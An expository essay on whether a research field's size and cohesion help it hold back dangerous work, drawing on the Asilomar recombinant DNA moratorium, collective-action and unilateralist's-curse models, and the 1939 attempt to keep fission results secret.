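# How the size and cohesion of a research field affect its ability to hold back dangerous work

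## What research restraint is, and what size and cohesion mean

Research restraint is the choice not to do or publish research because it might cause harm. Molecular biologists practised it in 1974, when they paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until a conference could weigh the dangers. About 150 scientists attended the conference, held at Asilomar in California in February 1975 (Greenfieldboyce, 2025, *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*). They replaced the pause with safety guidelines.

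One explanation for the success of the halt is that the field was small. Katja Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists eleven factors that participants or observers thought important. She gives size a single sentence, which says the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that the small field of those days made voluntary consensus easier to reach. Her note traces this to his 2003 book *Our Final Hour*, where he wrote that such a consensus would be far harder to reach now, because the community is far larger and commercial pressure has made competition more intense. In the summary of her chapter, Grace states the point without Rees's hedge, writing that small size "made it easier to organize anything".

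Rees has repeated the point since. *Martin Rees* (Physics Today, 2006) quotes a newspaper article in which he wrote nearly the same sentence, and his conference paper *Existential Risks* adds that the research community has also become more international. He does not count the researchers of 1974 or compare them with another field in any of these passages. The claim is a plausible guess by a well-informed outsider, and testing it requires some care about what "restraint" and "small" mean.

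### Withholding, moratorium, abandonment

Withholding is a form of restraint in which researchers have a result but do not release it. In 2013 a California team reported a new type of botulinum toxin but left out its genetic sequence, for fear that someone would make the toxin before an antitoxin existed. An editor of the journal told the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP (*Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*) that the team itself had proposed the omission. The editor expected the data to come out eventually. Other researchers later found the toxin less dangerous than the first report had suggested, CIDRAP reported.

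A moratorium is a form of restraint in which scientists agree to halt a class of experiments, usually for a limited time. The recombinant DNA moratorium began with a 1974 letter, reprinted in Physics Today, that had eleven signatories, the first of them the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were ways to stop the new molecules from spreading.

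Permanent abandonment has no such end condition. According to Nautilus, some teams considered building mirror bacteria, cells made from mirror-image versions of life's ordinary molecules, but swore off the work when they understood the risks. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, scientists want everyone else to abandon it too.

These forms of restraint overlap. Berg and his colleagues conceded that they might end up abandoning some of the experiments they had postponed, and a promise to abandon research permanently has been tested only for as long as it has existed. But the form of restraint determines how many people have to cooperate and for how long, and therefore which kind of smallness could help.

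### Three numbers inside "size"

Headcount is the number of people working in a field, whether or not they could produce the restricted result. A capable group is a laboratory, firm or team that could produce that result within the period in question. A point of control is an institution that much of the field's work must pass through, such as a funder, a journal or a supplier. People who call a field small may mean that it has few people, few capable groups or few points of control.

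In one hypothetical field of 10,000 people, a dangerous experiment needs a machine that only six laboratories own. One manufacturer built all six machines and services them. A second hypothetical field has 300 people in sixty laboratories, and any of those laboratories can do the field's dangerous experiment with reagents that dozens of companies sell.

| | First field | Second field |
|---|---|---|
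| Headcount | 10,000 | 300 |
| Capable groups | 6 | 60 |
| Suppliers of the essential tool | 1 | dozens |

The second field is about 33 times smaller by headcount, so if size means headcount, Rees's claim predicts that it will hold back more easily. Yet a moratorium in the first field needs the consent of only six laboratory heads, who can meet in a room. If one of them refuses to take part, the manufacturer can stop servicing the machine. A moratorium in the second field needs sixty consents, and no manufacturer can help enforce it. If size instead means the number of capable groups and points of control, the claim predicts that the first field will hold back more easily. Machine learning has a very large headcount, but only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, so it looks more like the first field than the second.

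The other thousands of people in the first field still matter because new capable groups come from among them, and a better method can quickly create many such groups without anyone new joining the field. Berg told Grace that his early technique needed so many enzymes, and so much skill in using them, that most people expected few laboratories to adopt it. A year later, a student in his laboratory found an enzyme that made the process easy.

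For this reason the phrase "within the period in question" is an important part of the definition. A one-year moratorium has to bind the groups that could do the experiment that year. Permanent abandonment has to bind every group that will ever be able to do it, which may be most of the field and some people outside it. Withholding a result falls somewhere in between, since it lasts until another group independently finds and publishes the same result.

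Rees argued in the 2006 article that an effective consensus must be worldwide, because the most dynamic researchers and companies would move from a country with strict rules to a more permissive one. Counting only the capable groups in one country will therefore make restraint look easier than it is.

### Cohesion, and how to observe it

Cohesion is how densely a field's members are linked by personal ties, shared norms and common institutions. Some of these links appear in records. Co-authorship shows who has worked together, doctoral supervision shows whether the leading researchers trained in the same few laboratories, and attendance lists show whether they go to the same conferences.

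The density of a field's co-authorship network, the obvious measure of cohesion, falls almost automatically as the field grows. Density is the share of possible pairs of researchers who have written together. A field of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so if everyone has 20 co-authors, density is 20/(*n* − 1). That is about 13% in a field of 150 people and 0.2% in a field of 10,000, although researchers in both have the same number of co-authors. A finding that dense fields hold back more often might therefore only show that small fields do.

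A better measure of cohesion counts the ties among the capable groups. Six laboratory heads, for example, form fifteen pairs. If twelve of those pairs have worked together, the density of their ties is 80%, however loosely connected the rest of the field is.

A field's ability to sanction is harder to observe, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. One indirect test is what a holdout (a capable group that refuses to join an agreement, or leaves it) would lose by going ahead, such as invitations, the goodwill of referees, students or grants. If it would lose little, the field may have little power to restrain anyone, even if many of its members are friends.

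In the recombinant DNA case, there is better evidence that cohesion mattered than that size did. Grace describes how the biologist Robert Pollack complained to Berg about an experiment Berg was planning. Berg was somewhat annoyed, but he talked it over with colleagues and then put the experiment on hold. At a 1973 research meeting, participants discussed the hazards informally one evening and voted the next morning to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Grace concludes that informal social mechanisms played an overwhelming part in producing the pause. She doesn't compare the field with a less cohesive one, so her study shows that social ties had an effect but not how large it was.

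Cohesion can also make people afraid to dissent. Grace reports a claim by Henry Bourne, a historian of the episode, who relied on Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two of the technique's inventors. Bourne claims that the atmosphere at Asilomar was so unpleasant that scientists were afraid to speak or vote as they believed. If he is right, some of the consensus there came from fear. Frightened people may comply as well as convinced ones while the pressure lasts, but anyone judging by the votes would overestimate how many would keep complying once it ended.

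### What small size comes bundled with

In 1974 the recombinant DNA field was new, barely commercial, largely dependent on one public funder, and alarming to think about. Each of these could also explain the restraint that Rees credits partly to the field's size.

In a new field, few careers or long programmes depend on the forbidden experiment, so researchers lose less by halting it. The loss was not trivial in this case. Maxine Singer, who co-chaired the 1973 meeting, recalled that participants could see an enormous range of questions opening up. But the halt was short, and Grace notes that the committee limited its list of deferred experiments partly so that others would accept it. Perhaps a larger field would also have accepted such a modest request.

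Rees mentions commercial competition and size in the same sentence, so his remark doesn't show which he thinks was responsible. Berg's recollections point more to money. Congress was considering a prohibition in the years after Asilomar, and Berg believes the idea died when investors began buying shares in Genentech, one of the first companies to exploit the technique. But he also recalls that industry followed the safety guidelines more faithfully than almost any academic centre, because companies could afford secure laboratories and feared that their neighbours would picket them. Those guidelines allowed the work to continue, however, so following them is a weaker test of commercial restraint than stopping would have been.

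The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most of the research and made the post-Asilomar guidelines a condition of its grants. This is a strong explanation of why laboratories obeyed the guidelines, but a weaker one of why everybody observed the moratorium even though, as Grace points out, nobody enforced it.

The threat was also easy to picture, although scientists at the time often called the hazards speculative. Anyone could imagine a cancer gene inside a common gut bacterium, and Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain* had already given the public a story about a runaway microbe. Lawyers added a more personal fear on the last evening at Asilomar, when the law professor Roger Dworkin described what might happen to researchers and their institutions if someone came to harm. Berg thought the legal and ethical talks that night changed the outcome of the meeting. Those talks help to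 explain the recommendations of 1975, but not why laboratories had already stopped work in 1974.

A single case in which all five possible causes were present cannot show which of them mattered. Separating the effect of size from the others takes cases where they don't occur together, such as a small field with many companies or a large one with a single funder. A broader survey gives some reason to doubt the role of size, because it names the rival causes and leaves size out. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas suggests that actors have found it easier to give up a technology unilaterally when development was long and had no profitable intermediate steps, when one institution owned the effort, or when the public disliked the technology, though he does not present the list as complete.

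### The selection problem

The cases are also hard to identify and assess. Maas has compiled a list of about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment. He says many of them still need much more analysis, and his ratings of how strong the restraint was are subjective. The sample in his essay includes abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, a cancelled Soviet computer network and a nuclear-powered aircraft. He thinks such cases are easy to miss because people remember the weapons that states built and the arms-control treaties that failed, but pay little attention to technologies that nobody built. When a record of such a technology does survive, later readers tend to assume that it could never have worked, so they miss both the restraint and the motive for it. Maas concludes that history contains more restraint than most people suppose.

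For a claim about field size, how much restraint goes unrecorded matters less than which fields it goes unrecorded in. A researcher who drops an experiment after a colleague telephones usually leaves no trace. Berg's decision is on record because colleagues knew of it and a famous conference followed. If such quiet decisions are more common in small, close fields, the record understates how much being small can help a field hold back dangerous work. A published moratorium accompanied by a conference is much harder to overlook, and Asilomar's fame has made it the usual example. How visible these cases are does not depend on how often restraint succeeds.

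A list of successes also leaves out how often each field could have held back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small fields faced a dangerous choice 400 times and held back 40 times, while large fields faced one 50 times and held back 10 times. The list would show four times as many successes for small fields, even though they held back in 10% of cases and large fields in 20%. Adding more successes would not fix this. The list also needs cases where people could have held back but went ahead. The most useful of these are failures in small, close-knit fields, such as the attempt to keep fission results secret in 1939.

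Some of Maas's examples do not involve a decision made because of possible harm. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years, apparently because nobody thought of it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower test: an actor must have been able to expect substantial value from a technology and have passed it up out of concern for harms that would not fall directly on that actor. Korzekwa (2023) reported in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* that, by April 2023, a colleague had recently finished case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Asilomar would fit this test awkwardly, because a dangerous gut bacterium would have reached the people working at the bench first, and many of the scientists at Asilomar also wanted to keep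 legislators out of their laboratories.

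## Why each added research group makes restraint harder

The effect of a field's size is hard to isolate in past cases, but theory can show where such an effect would come from. The usual starting point is the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which is about groups of every kind. Olson claimed that the self-interested members of a large group will usually do nothing for their common interest, even when they all agree on what it is, and will act only if someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward.

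### Olson's argument about shares

Olson calls a good public for a group if, once one member has it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the others, as with national defence. He counts any goal a group shares as a public good for that group. If a moratorium spares a field a terrible accident or a hostile law, it benefits the laboratories that kept working as well as those that stopped. Each laboratory head therefore has some reason to keep working and let the others stop.

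A member of a group gains by providing a shared good alone if its own share of the benefit is greater than the total cost. Suppose that a moratorium is worth 100 units to a field and that organising it costs 8. In a field of five equal laboratories, each gets 20 units of benefit, so any of them would be willing to organise the moratorium alone. This remains true up to twelve laboratories. With thirteen, each gets about 7.7 units, so none will organise it alone, and with fifty each gets only 2.

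Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a collective good to provide it alone. In an "intermediate" group nobody gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice when one stops contributing. Such a group may obtain the good, but only with some coordination. In a "latent" group nobody notices whether a single member contributes, and Olson is certain that the group will get nothing without coercion or separate rewards. Size is not the only factor, because one member with a very large stake can make a sizeable group privileged, though that member then carries a disproportionate share of the burden.

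Organising also takes more work as a group grows, because someone has to find the members, bargain with them and keep them informed. As evidence, Olson cites a study of a large bank in which committees that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. But a bank chooses the size of its committees to suit their purpose, so these figures are weak evidence of what happens as a research field grows.

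A more serious difficulty in applying the argument to dangerous research is that safety from a laboratory-made epidemic is worth as much to a laboratory head in a field of 500 groups as in a field of five. The example above instead divided a fixed benefit of 100 units among more and more laboratories. Olson conceded in a footnote that a large group could obtain a little of a good whose cost did not rise as people joined, but he thought such cases trivial in practice. His argument about shares therefore better explains why few people volunteer to organise a halt than why an organised halt breaks down.

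### Total effort and the weakest link

In Olson's basic model, the members' contributions add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in a 1983 article that some public goods depend instead on the smallest contribution, and he called these weakest-link goods. If each resident of a low-lying island maintains a stretch of its sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are, so that stretch determines how well everyone is protected.

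Secrecy is a weakest-link good. If 49 of 50 laboratories withhold a result and the fiftieth publishes it, everyone can read it. Whether a moratorium is one too depends on the danger. If people fear a laboratory accident, each laboratory that stops removes some of the risk, and 49 of them achieve most of what all 50 would. But if people fear what the world could do with the first successful experiment, a single holdout can undo the whole effort.

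Hirshleifer concluded that weakest-link goods suffer less from free riding than other public goods. A laboratory cannot leave secrecy to the others, because if it publishes, it loses the benefit of the secret too. Olson quotes David Hume's description of the same incentive. Hume says that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, since each sees that his own failure would end the project, but that a thousand people could not manage it. A laboratory deciding whether to keep a secret has the same incentive as one of the two neighbours, however many laboratories the field has.

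Rivalry can undermine restraint. Olson observed that firms colluding to keep prices up almost always need every firm in the market to take part, because even one outsider can usually expand its sales and capture the gains. Similarly, when other laboratories observe a moratorium, a holdout faces less competition to make the discovery first, so their restraint makes defection more rewarding. Whether a laboratory holds back then depends on whether it values the common safety more than credit for the discovery.

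Some goods need a minimum number of cooperators, which places them between total-effort and weakest-link goods. In *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026) study a game in which *N* players avoid a possible loss if at least *M* of them contribute. A weakest-link good is the case where *M* equals *N*. A player's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly *M* − 1 others contribute, so the player has to estimate how likely that is. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also cite research in which uncertainty about *M* generally made cooperation worse. A research field could easily face that uncertainty, for instance if nobody knew whether a vague conference talk would be enough to let other laboratories repeat an experiment.

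### The arithmetic of a single defection

Suppose that each of *n* capable groups has a probability *p* of defecting during some period, and that their decisions are independent. All of them hold with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one defects is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The same formula gives the reliability each group needs. For a 90% chance that all *n* groups hold back, each group's chance of failing to do so, *p*, can be no higher than 1 − 0.9^(1/*n*).

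| Capable groups | Chance of at least one defection if *p* is 1% | Highest *p* that gives a 90% chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 5% | about 2.1% |
| 50 | about 39% | about 0.21% |
| 500 | about 99% | about 0.021% |

To keep the overall risk the same, a field with ten times as many capable groups needs each group to be about ten times as reliable. Lengthening the period of restraint raises the risk in the same way as adding groups. If *p* is 1% a year, five groups that must hold back for ten years run the same 39% risk of at least one failure as fifty groups that must hold back for one year. This is a strong reason to keep a moratorium short.

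Nobody has measured *p* for a real field, so these figures show how quickly restraint gets harder as a field grows, but they do not predict how any field will behave. Real groups also differ from one another. Suppose 49 groups each have a 0.1% chance of defecting and one has a 40% chance. The average is about 0.9%, close to the 1% in the table, and the chance of at least one defection is 43%. Without that one group, the chance falls to about 5%. Persuading it would therefore reduce the risk far more than making the other 49 more careful, and a small field that contains an unwilling group can be worse off than a large one that doesn't. In 1939, the physicist Frédéric Joliot's refusal to withhold fission results undermined restraint even though there were very few capable teams.

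Decisions are rarely independent either. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody is tempted, and that in the tenth a shared shock, such as a war, gives each of fifty groups a 10% chance of defecting. The average *p* is still 1% a year, but the chance of at least one defection in a given year drops from 39% to about 10%. When the shock comes, however, about five groups will defect on average.

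Fear of being overtaken undermines the incentive that Hirshleifer found in weakest-link goods, and does so more as a field grows. A laboratory's restraint protects a secret only if every other laboratory also holds back. If each has a 1% chance of defecting, a laboratory in a field of 50 can be 61% confident that the other 49 will hold back, but one in a field of 500 can be less than 1% confident of the other 499. The laboratory in the larger field can reasonably think that the result will come out anyway and that it may as well take the credit. Its own probability of defecting, *p*, then rises well above 1%. Because the effect starts with expectations, a field that can reassure its members about one another may avoid much of it.

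### When every group means well

The formula doesn't explain why a group would defect. Ambition is one possible reason, but the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that having more people able to act raises the risk even when everyone cares only about the common good. In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the team think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

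In their model, a project has a true value *V*\*, which is negative if the project does harm. Each of *N* agents estimates this value with a random error, as likely to be too high as too low, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*, one agent goes ahead with a harmful project with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*), and at least one of the *N* does so with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*. This is the defection formula again, except that *p* now comes from honest misjudgement.

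Bostrom and colleagues use normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the true value is −1, the chance that at least one of four agents goes ahead is about 50%. The table below applies their formula to larger fields and more harmful projects.

| True value of the project | One agent misjudges it | At least one of 5 | At least one of 50 | At least one of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
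| −1 | 16% | 58% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 68% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 6.5% | 49% |

Almost no one would attempt a plainly disastrous project, so even a field of fifty groups will probably leave it alone. The unilateralist's curse is worst when a project's harm is modest compared with people's uncertainty about it. It can also be difficult to count the agents who could act. Bostrom and colleagues recall that in the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

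When any group can act alone, the most optimistic estimate decides, and that estimate tends to move further above the truth as groups are added, even though the average of independent estimates tends to approach it. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the bias. They discuss several ways to do this. Agents can pool their evidence, although this is hard when the evidence is itself dangerous. They can require a larger estimated benefit before acting, just as sensible bidders lower their bids because the winner tends to be whoever has overestimated the prize most. In one version of the model, the best threshold rises from 0 for a lone agent to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. Agents can also keep their own opinions and leave the decision to an institution or a majority vote, a policy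 that Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought".

Well-meaning agents who can't talk to one another can still have reason to keep to such caution. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved that when agents have the same preferences and equally good evidence, the best strategy they can all share is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. When this strategy involves chance, the equilibrium is weak, because a single agent can change the odds it uses without making the expected result better or worse.

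In a simple example of this caution, fifteen laboratories each assess a project that is equally likely to do good or an equal amount of harm, and each assessment is right 75% of the time. If every laboratory with a favourable assessment proceeds, 99% of harmful projects go ahead. If the laboratories cannot communicate, their best shared strategy is for each one with a favourable assessment to proceed with a probability of about 15%. Then 43% of harmful projects still go ahead, and 18% of good ones do not. If the laboratories hold a majority vote and obey it, they choose wrongly less than 2% of the time.

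If a field has only five laboratories and each acts alone, harmful projects go ahead 76% of the time, less often than with fifteen. If the five vote, they choose wrongly about 10% of the time, more often than fifteen do. So adding laboratories makes outcomes worse when they act separately and better when they decide together. Rees's claim about small fields assumes something like separate action. The advantage of voting, however, depends on everyone obeying the result and on the assessments being independent. Scientists who trained in the same few laboratories may share the same mistakes, so the cohesion that makes a vote possible can also make it less informative. *Conformity in Scientific Networks (2023)*, which analyses a model of how researchers influence one another, likewise finds that a tendency to conform affects a community's beliefs in complex ways and is sometimes harmful.

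Armstrong accepted the theory of the curse but later questioned how often it matters, arguing in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that institutions have often already adapted to it. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch side effects. He thinks the curse deserves most attention where such safeguards are missing, in cases of rare but extreme risk, poor regulation or new technology. Research dangerous enough to prompt a moratorium will often involve all three, so his response eases concern about many everyday cases but does much less to ease concern about this kind of research.

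A broader objection is that people who act alone have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong essay, gives Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and the medical reformer Ignaz Semmelweis as examples. It adds that conformity, loyalty and punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so a further principle of conformity would hold back progress. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) had anticipated part of this objection in an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*. They admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing for their argument. They suggested that the curse may once have offset excessive deference to authority, and that humanity may have been lucky, since its many separate bets on innovation amounted to one large bet that paid off.

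The historical examples weaken the case for restraint in dangerous research less than they seem to. In several of them, one person opposes an authority with different values, whereas the model concerns people who share an aim but disagree about the facts. Another of the essay's examples, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, showed restraint by declining to treat a missile warning as real. The essay acknowledges that weapons technology calls for particular caution, but treats well-meaning individuals as a minor factor there because the harms are widely understood. The table above partly supports that view. Misjudgement is rare when harm is obvious, but much more common when experts disagree about whether a result is dangerous.

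### What weakens the effect of numbers

Olson thought large groups could still act if they had what he called selective incentives, meaning rewards or punishments that depend on whether each member contributes. He pointed out that no major modern state has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions instead of taxes, despite its citizens' patriotism. An incentive works only if it is worth more to a member than what the member gives up by contributing. Losing a grant may therefore stop a university laboratory that depends on it, but it means little to a company with private investors.

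Selective incentives require someone to monitor and someone to punish, and Olson's readers often assumed that a government would have to do both. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged the "zero contribution thesis", the claim that self-interested people will contribute nothing to a public good. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* examined pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed for long periods. In the lasting ones, the monitors were usually users themselves or answerable to the users. Penalties were mild for a first offence and grew with repetition, which kept people who had broken a rule once from leaving the arrangement.

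Research fields could copy some of this. Colleagues notice what a laboratory orders, whom it hires and what its students present, and those in close-knit fields presumably notice more. But mild penalties suit a fishery because it can survive one illegal catch, whereas one publication is enough to reveal a secret. Punishment cannot make the result secret again, so it has to be severe and certain enough to deter everyone the first time. Ostrom's findings are therefore more encouraging for a moratorium on accident-prone experiments, where a single violation adds a little risk, than for keeping results secret.

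Larger groups sometimes have an advantage. In 2001 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray published a model of groups that put effort into competing for a prize. If the burden on each member rises steeply enough as the member does more, the larger group is more likely to win, even when it has to divide the prize among more people, because its members can match a small group's total effort without any of them straining. If the burden rises less steeply, the larger group can still win, provided that enough of the prize is a public good. This helps a big field with work in which members' contributions add up, such as paying for inspectors or lobbying for a law. It doesn't help with secrecy, because extra effort by 499 laboratories cannot make up for a publication by the 500th.

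Some groups would hold back if they knew that others would too. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, analyses a contract for people with controversial opinions who are afraid to speak first. They sign a statement in private, and an administrator publishes the names only if enough people sign. In one worked example, on an index of how favourable conditions are, people begin to join at 0.618 under the contract and at 0.643 if they have to speak openly from the start. The gain in this example is fairly small, and it depends on a core of committed signatories, a reachable threshold, and an administrator whom people trust not to leak the list. Another drawback is that people bear the burden of signing even when the threshold isn't met.

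Cashman's paper concerns public statements, but laboratories could use the same device for a moratorium, with each promising to stop only once a certain number have promised. No laboratory would then stop alone while its rivals carried on. For a weakest-link good, the threshold would have to include every capable group. If each group is 95% likely to sign, five groups will all sign 77% of the time, but fifty will all sign only 8% of the time. Olson also warned that when a pledge needs every member, each one can refuse to sign until it gets something in return. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the reverse of the curse, because the most pessimistic judge of an agreement can block it. A lower threshold makes the agreement harder to block but leaves some groups free to continue.

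A conditional promise also has to be kept after the threshold is met. Publishing a name is a single act, but stopping research is a continuing commitment, and others may be unable to see whether a group is honoring it. AI companies whose leaders spoke in 2026 of slowing down together have the same problem, because a company willing to stop if its rivals do still has to know whether they have stopped.

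## Personal networks and the attempt to keep fission results secret, 1939–1940

Laboratory heads deciding whether to keep a secret have to guess what other laboratories will do, and they base their guesses largely on what they know of the people there. In 1939 a few nuclear physicists tried to use personal ties to stop Nazi Germany from learning how to release the energy in uranium. The attempt collapsed within weeks, even though only two groups were then doing the key experiment. A year later, a committee of American physicists kept the results of many more laboratories out of print.

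### Invisible colleges

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, wrote in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) about "invisible colleges", informal networks of leading researchers who exchange results and opinions before publication. He thought personal relationships limited such a group to about a hundred members. In a passage quoted in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, he explains that members gain prestige and the approval of their peers, and that the groups have elaborate arrangements for circulating unfinished drafts. Price (1965) later looked for these groups in citations. He found that recent papers formed clumps with many links inside each clump and few between them, and that a typical clump was the work of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two. The sociologist Diana Crane made the subject better known with *Invisible Colleges* (1972). In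 *This Week's Citation Classic*, she judged that later studies had mostly supported the book's ideas.

Price was explaining how scientists communicate, but the same ties could help them agree to hold back dangerous results. A member who wants to propose an agreement can get introduced to the people who must consent. Those people can ask a friend whether the proposer is reliable, and they will find a proposal from someone eminent harder to ignore. Because drafts circulate early, members may hear of a dangerous result before a journal prints it. Anyone who breaks the agreement also risks losing the good opinion of the hundred or so people who matter most to their career.

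If a college cannot grow much beyond a hundred people, a field that expands from 100 researchers to 10,000 will have many colleges. Restraint then depends on whether the capable groups all belong to the same one. If they do, somebody probably knows everyone who has to agree, however large the rest of the field is. Nuclear physics in 1939 looks favourable by this measure, since a handful of friends could send a letter or telegram to every laboratory that worried them.

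### Szilard's plan

At the end of 1938, physicists and chemists in Germany, Sweden and Denmark discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits in two when a neutron hits it. If each split releases neutrons that split at least one more nucleus on average, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction, which could drive a power station or possibly a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler came to power, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed Szilard's campaign for secrecy from private papers and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his proposed chain reaction would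 not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money, because he had patented his ideas, and they found scientific secrecy alien.

By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, with no job or home. The leading nuclear physicist there was Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Fascist Italy. When Szilard sent word to him through their colleague Isidor Rabi that fission work ought to be secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" In *America 1938 through November 1940*, a set of drafts for his memoirs, Szilard recalled going with Rabi to ask Fermi why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him he put it at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Fermi and Szilard both feared Hitler and thought they were being cautious, Fermi by not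 exaggerating an unproven idea and Szilard by assuming it was true.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group he correctly guessed was working on fission. He warned that fission might release neutrons and so make bombs possible, and that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject. Nobody had agreed on anything yet, but he would cable if they did. Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, did not reply. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, asking for help for a refugee scientist. He did not mention secrecy, but he said he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was. This letter was the only direct contact between the leaders of the two capable groups, and it gave Joliot a reason to hurry.

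No cable came, and the French assumed that Szilard's friends had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The experiment required ingenuity and a powerful radioactive source, because the few neutrons from fission were hard to distinguish from the many used to cause it. Weart found that only the Columbia group was then doing anything similar.

The Columbia physicists had just reached the same result. As they finished writing it up on 15 March, German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. The physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the next day. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal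 to delay publication.

Then they learned of the French note. Fermi said that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the average number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, since Columbia could read his results but he could not read theirs. This was the closest anyone came to proposing a sanction, and it could work only if Joliot needed Columbia's data more than he wanted credit for publishing first. Fermi was unconvinced, so they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who did not decide quickly.

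### Who agreed, and how the request reached Paris

While Pegram hesitated, Szilard's circle looked for a way to approach Joliot again. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré physicist, was a close friend of Halban, so he and Szilard drafted a telegram to Halban, which Weisskopf signed. They proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would delay printing them until it was clear that they could do no harm. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The dates the journals received the papers would settle who had discovered what. The invisible college would have gone on exchanging results, but outsiders who normally learned of them from the journals would not have seen them.

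Most people whom the group approached agreed quickly:

- In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two leading physicists, promised their support, and Szilard's circle expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate.
- In Washington, a team at the Carnegie Institution that had detected some late-arriving neutrons promised to withhold future papers.
- Niels Bohr, the most eminent of them, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that physicists could hide important results from the military. He still went along and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait, though apparently he did not post it at once.
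- John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, could put anyone who wrote about fission neutrons in touch with the group.

Within about three weeks of Germany marching into Czechoslovakia, the plan needed little more than French consent. Around 5 April Joliot, Halban and Kowarski cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American science news agency, had publicised the Washington team's neutrons in February. Szilard replied that those neutrons were harmless and that the Washington team had promised to cooperate. Joliot answered that he wanted to publish now. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number is large enough to suggest that a chain reaction is possible.

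### Why Joliot refused

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, attributes Joliot's refusal "apparently" to one letter that the *Physical Review* had published before all the Americans had joined the agreement. The French cable gave roughly the same reason. But Joliot did not change his mind when Szilard corrected the French about the Washington work, so this can hardly have been the decisive reason.

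Weart found several other motives in the later recollections of members of the French team. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy in principle. His team thought a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years off, if anyone could build one at all. They expected nuclear power much sooner, and feared they would struggle to raise money for it if others beat them to the discoveries. They also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands, and thought German and Soviet physicists surely already knew that chain reactions mattered.

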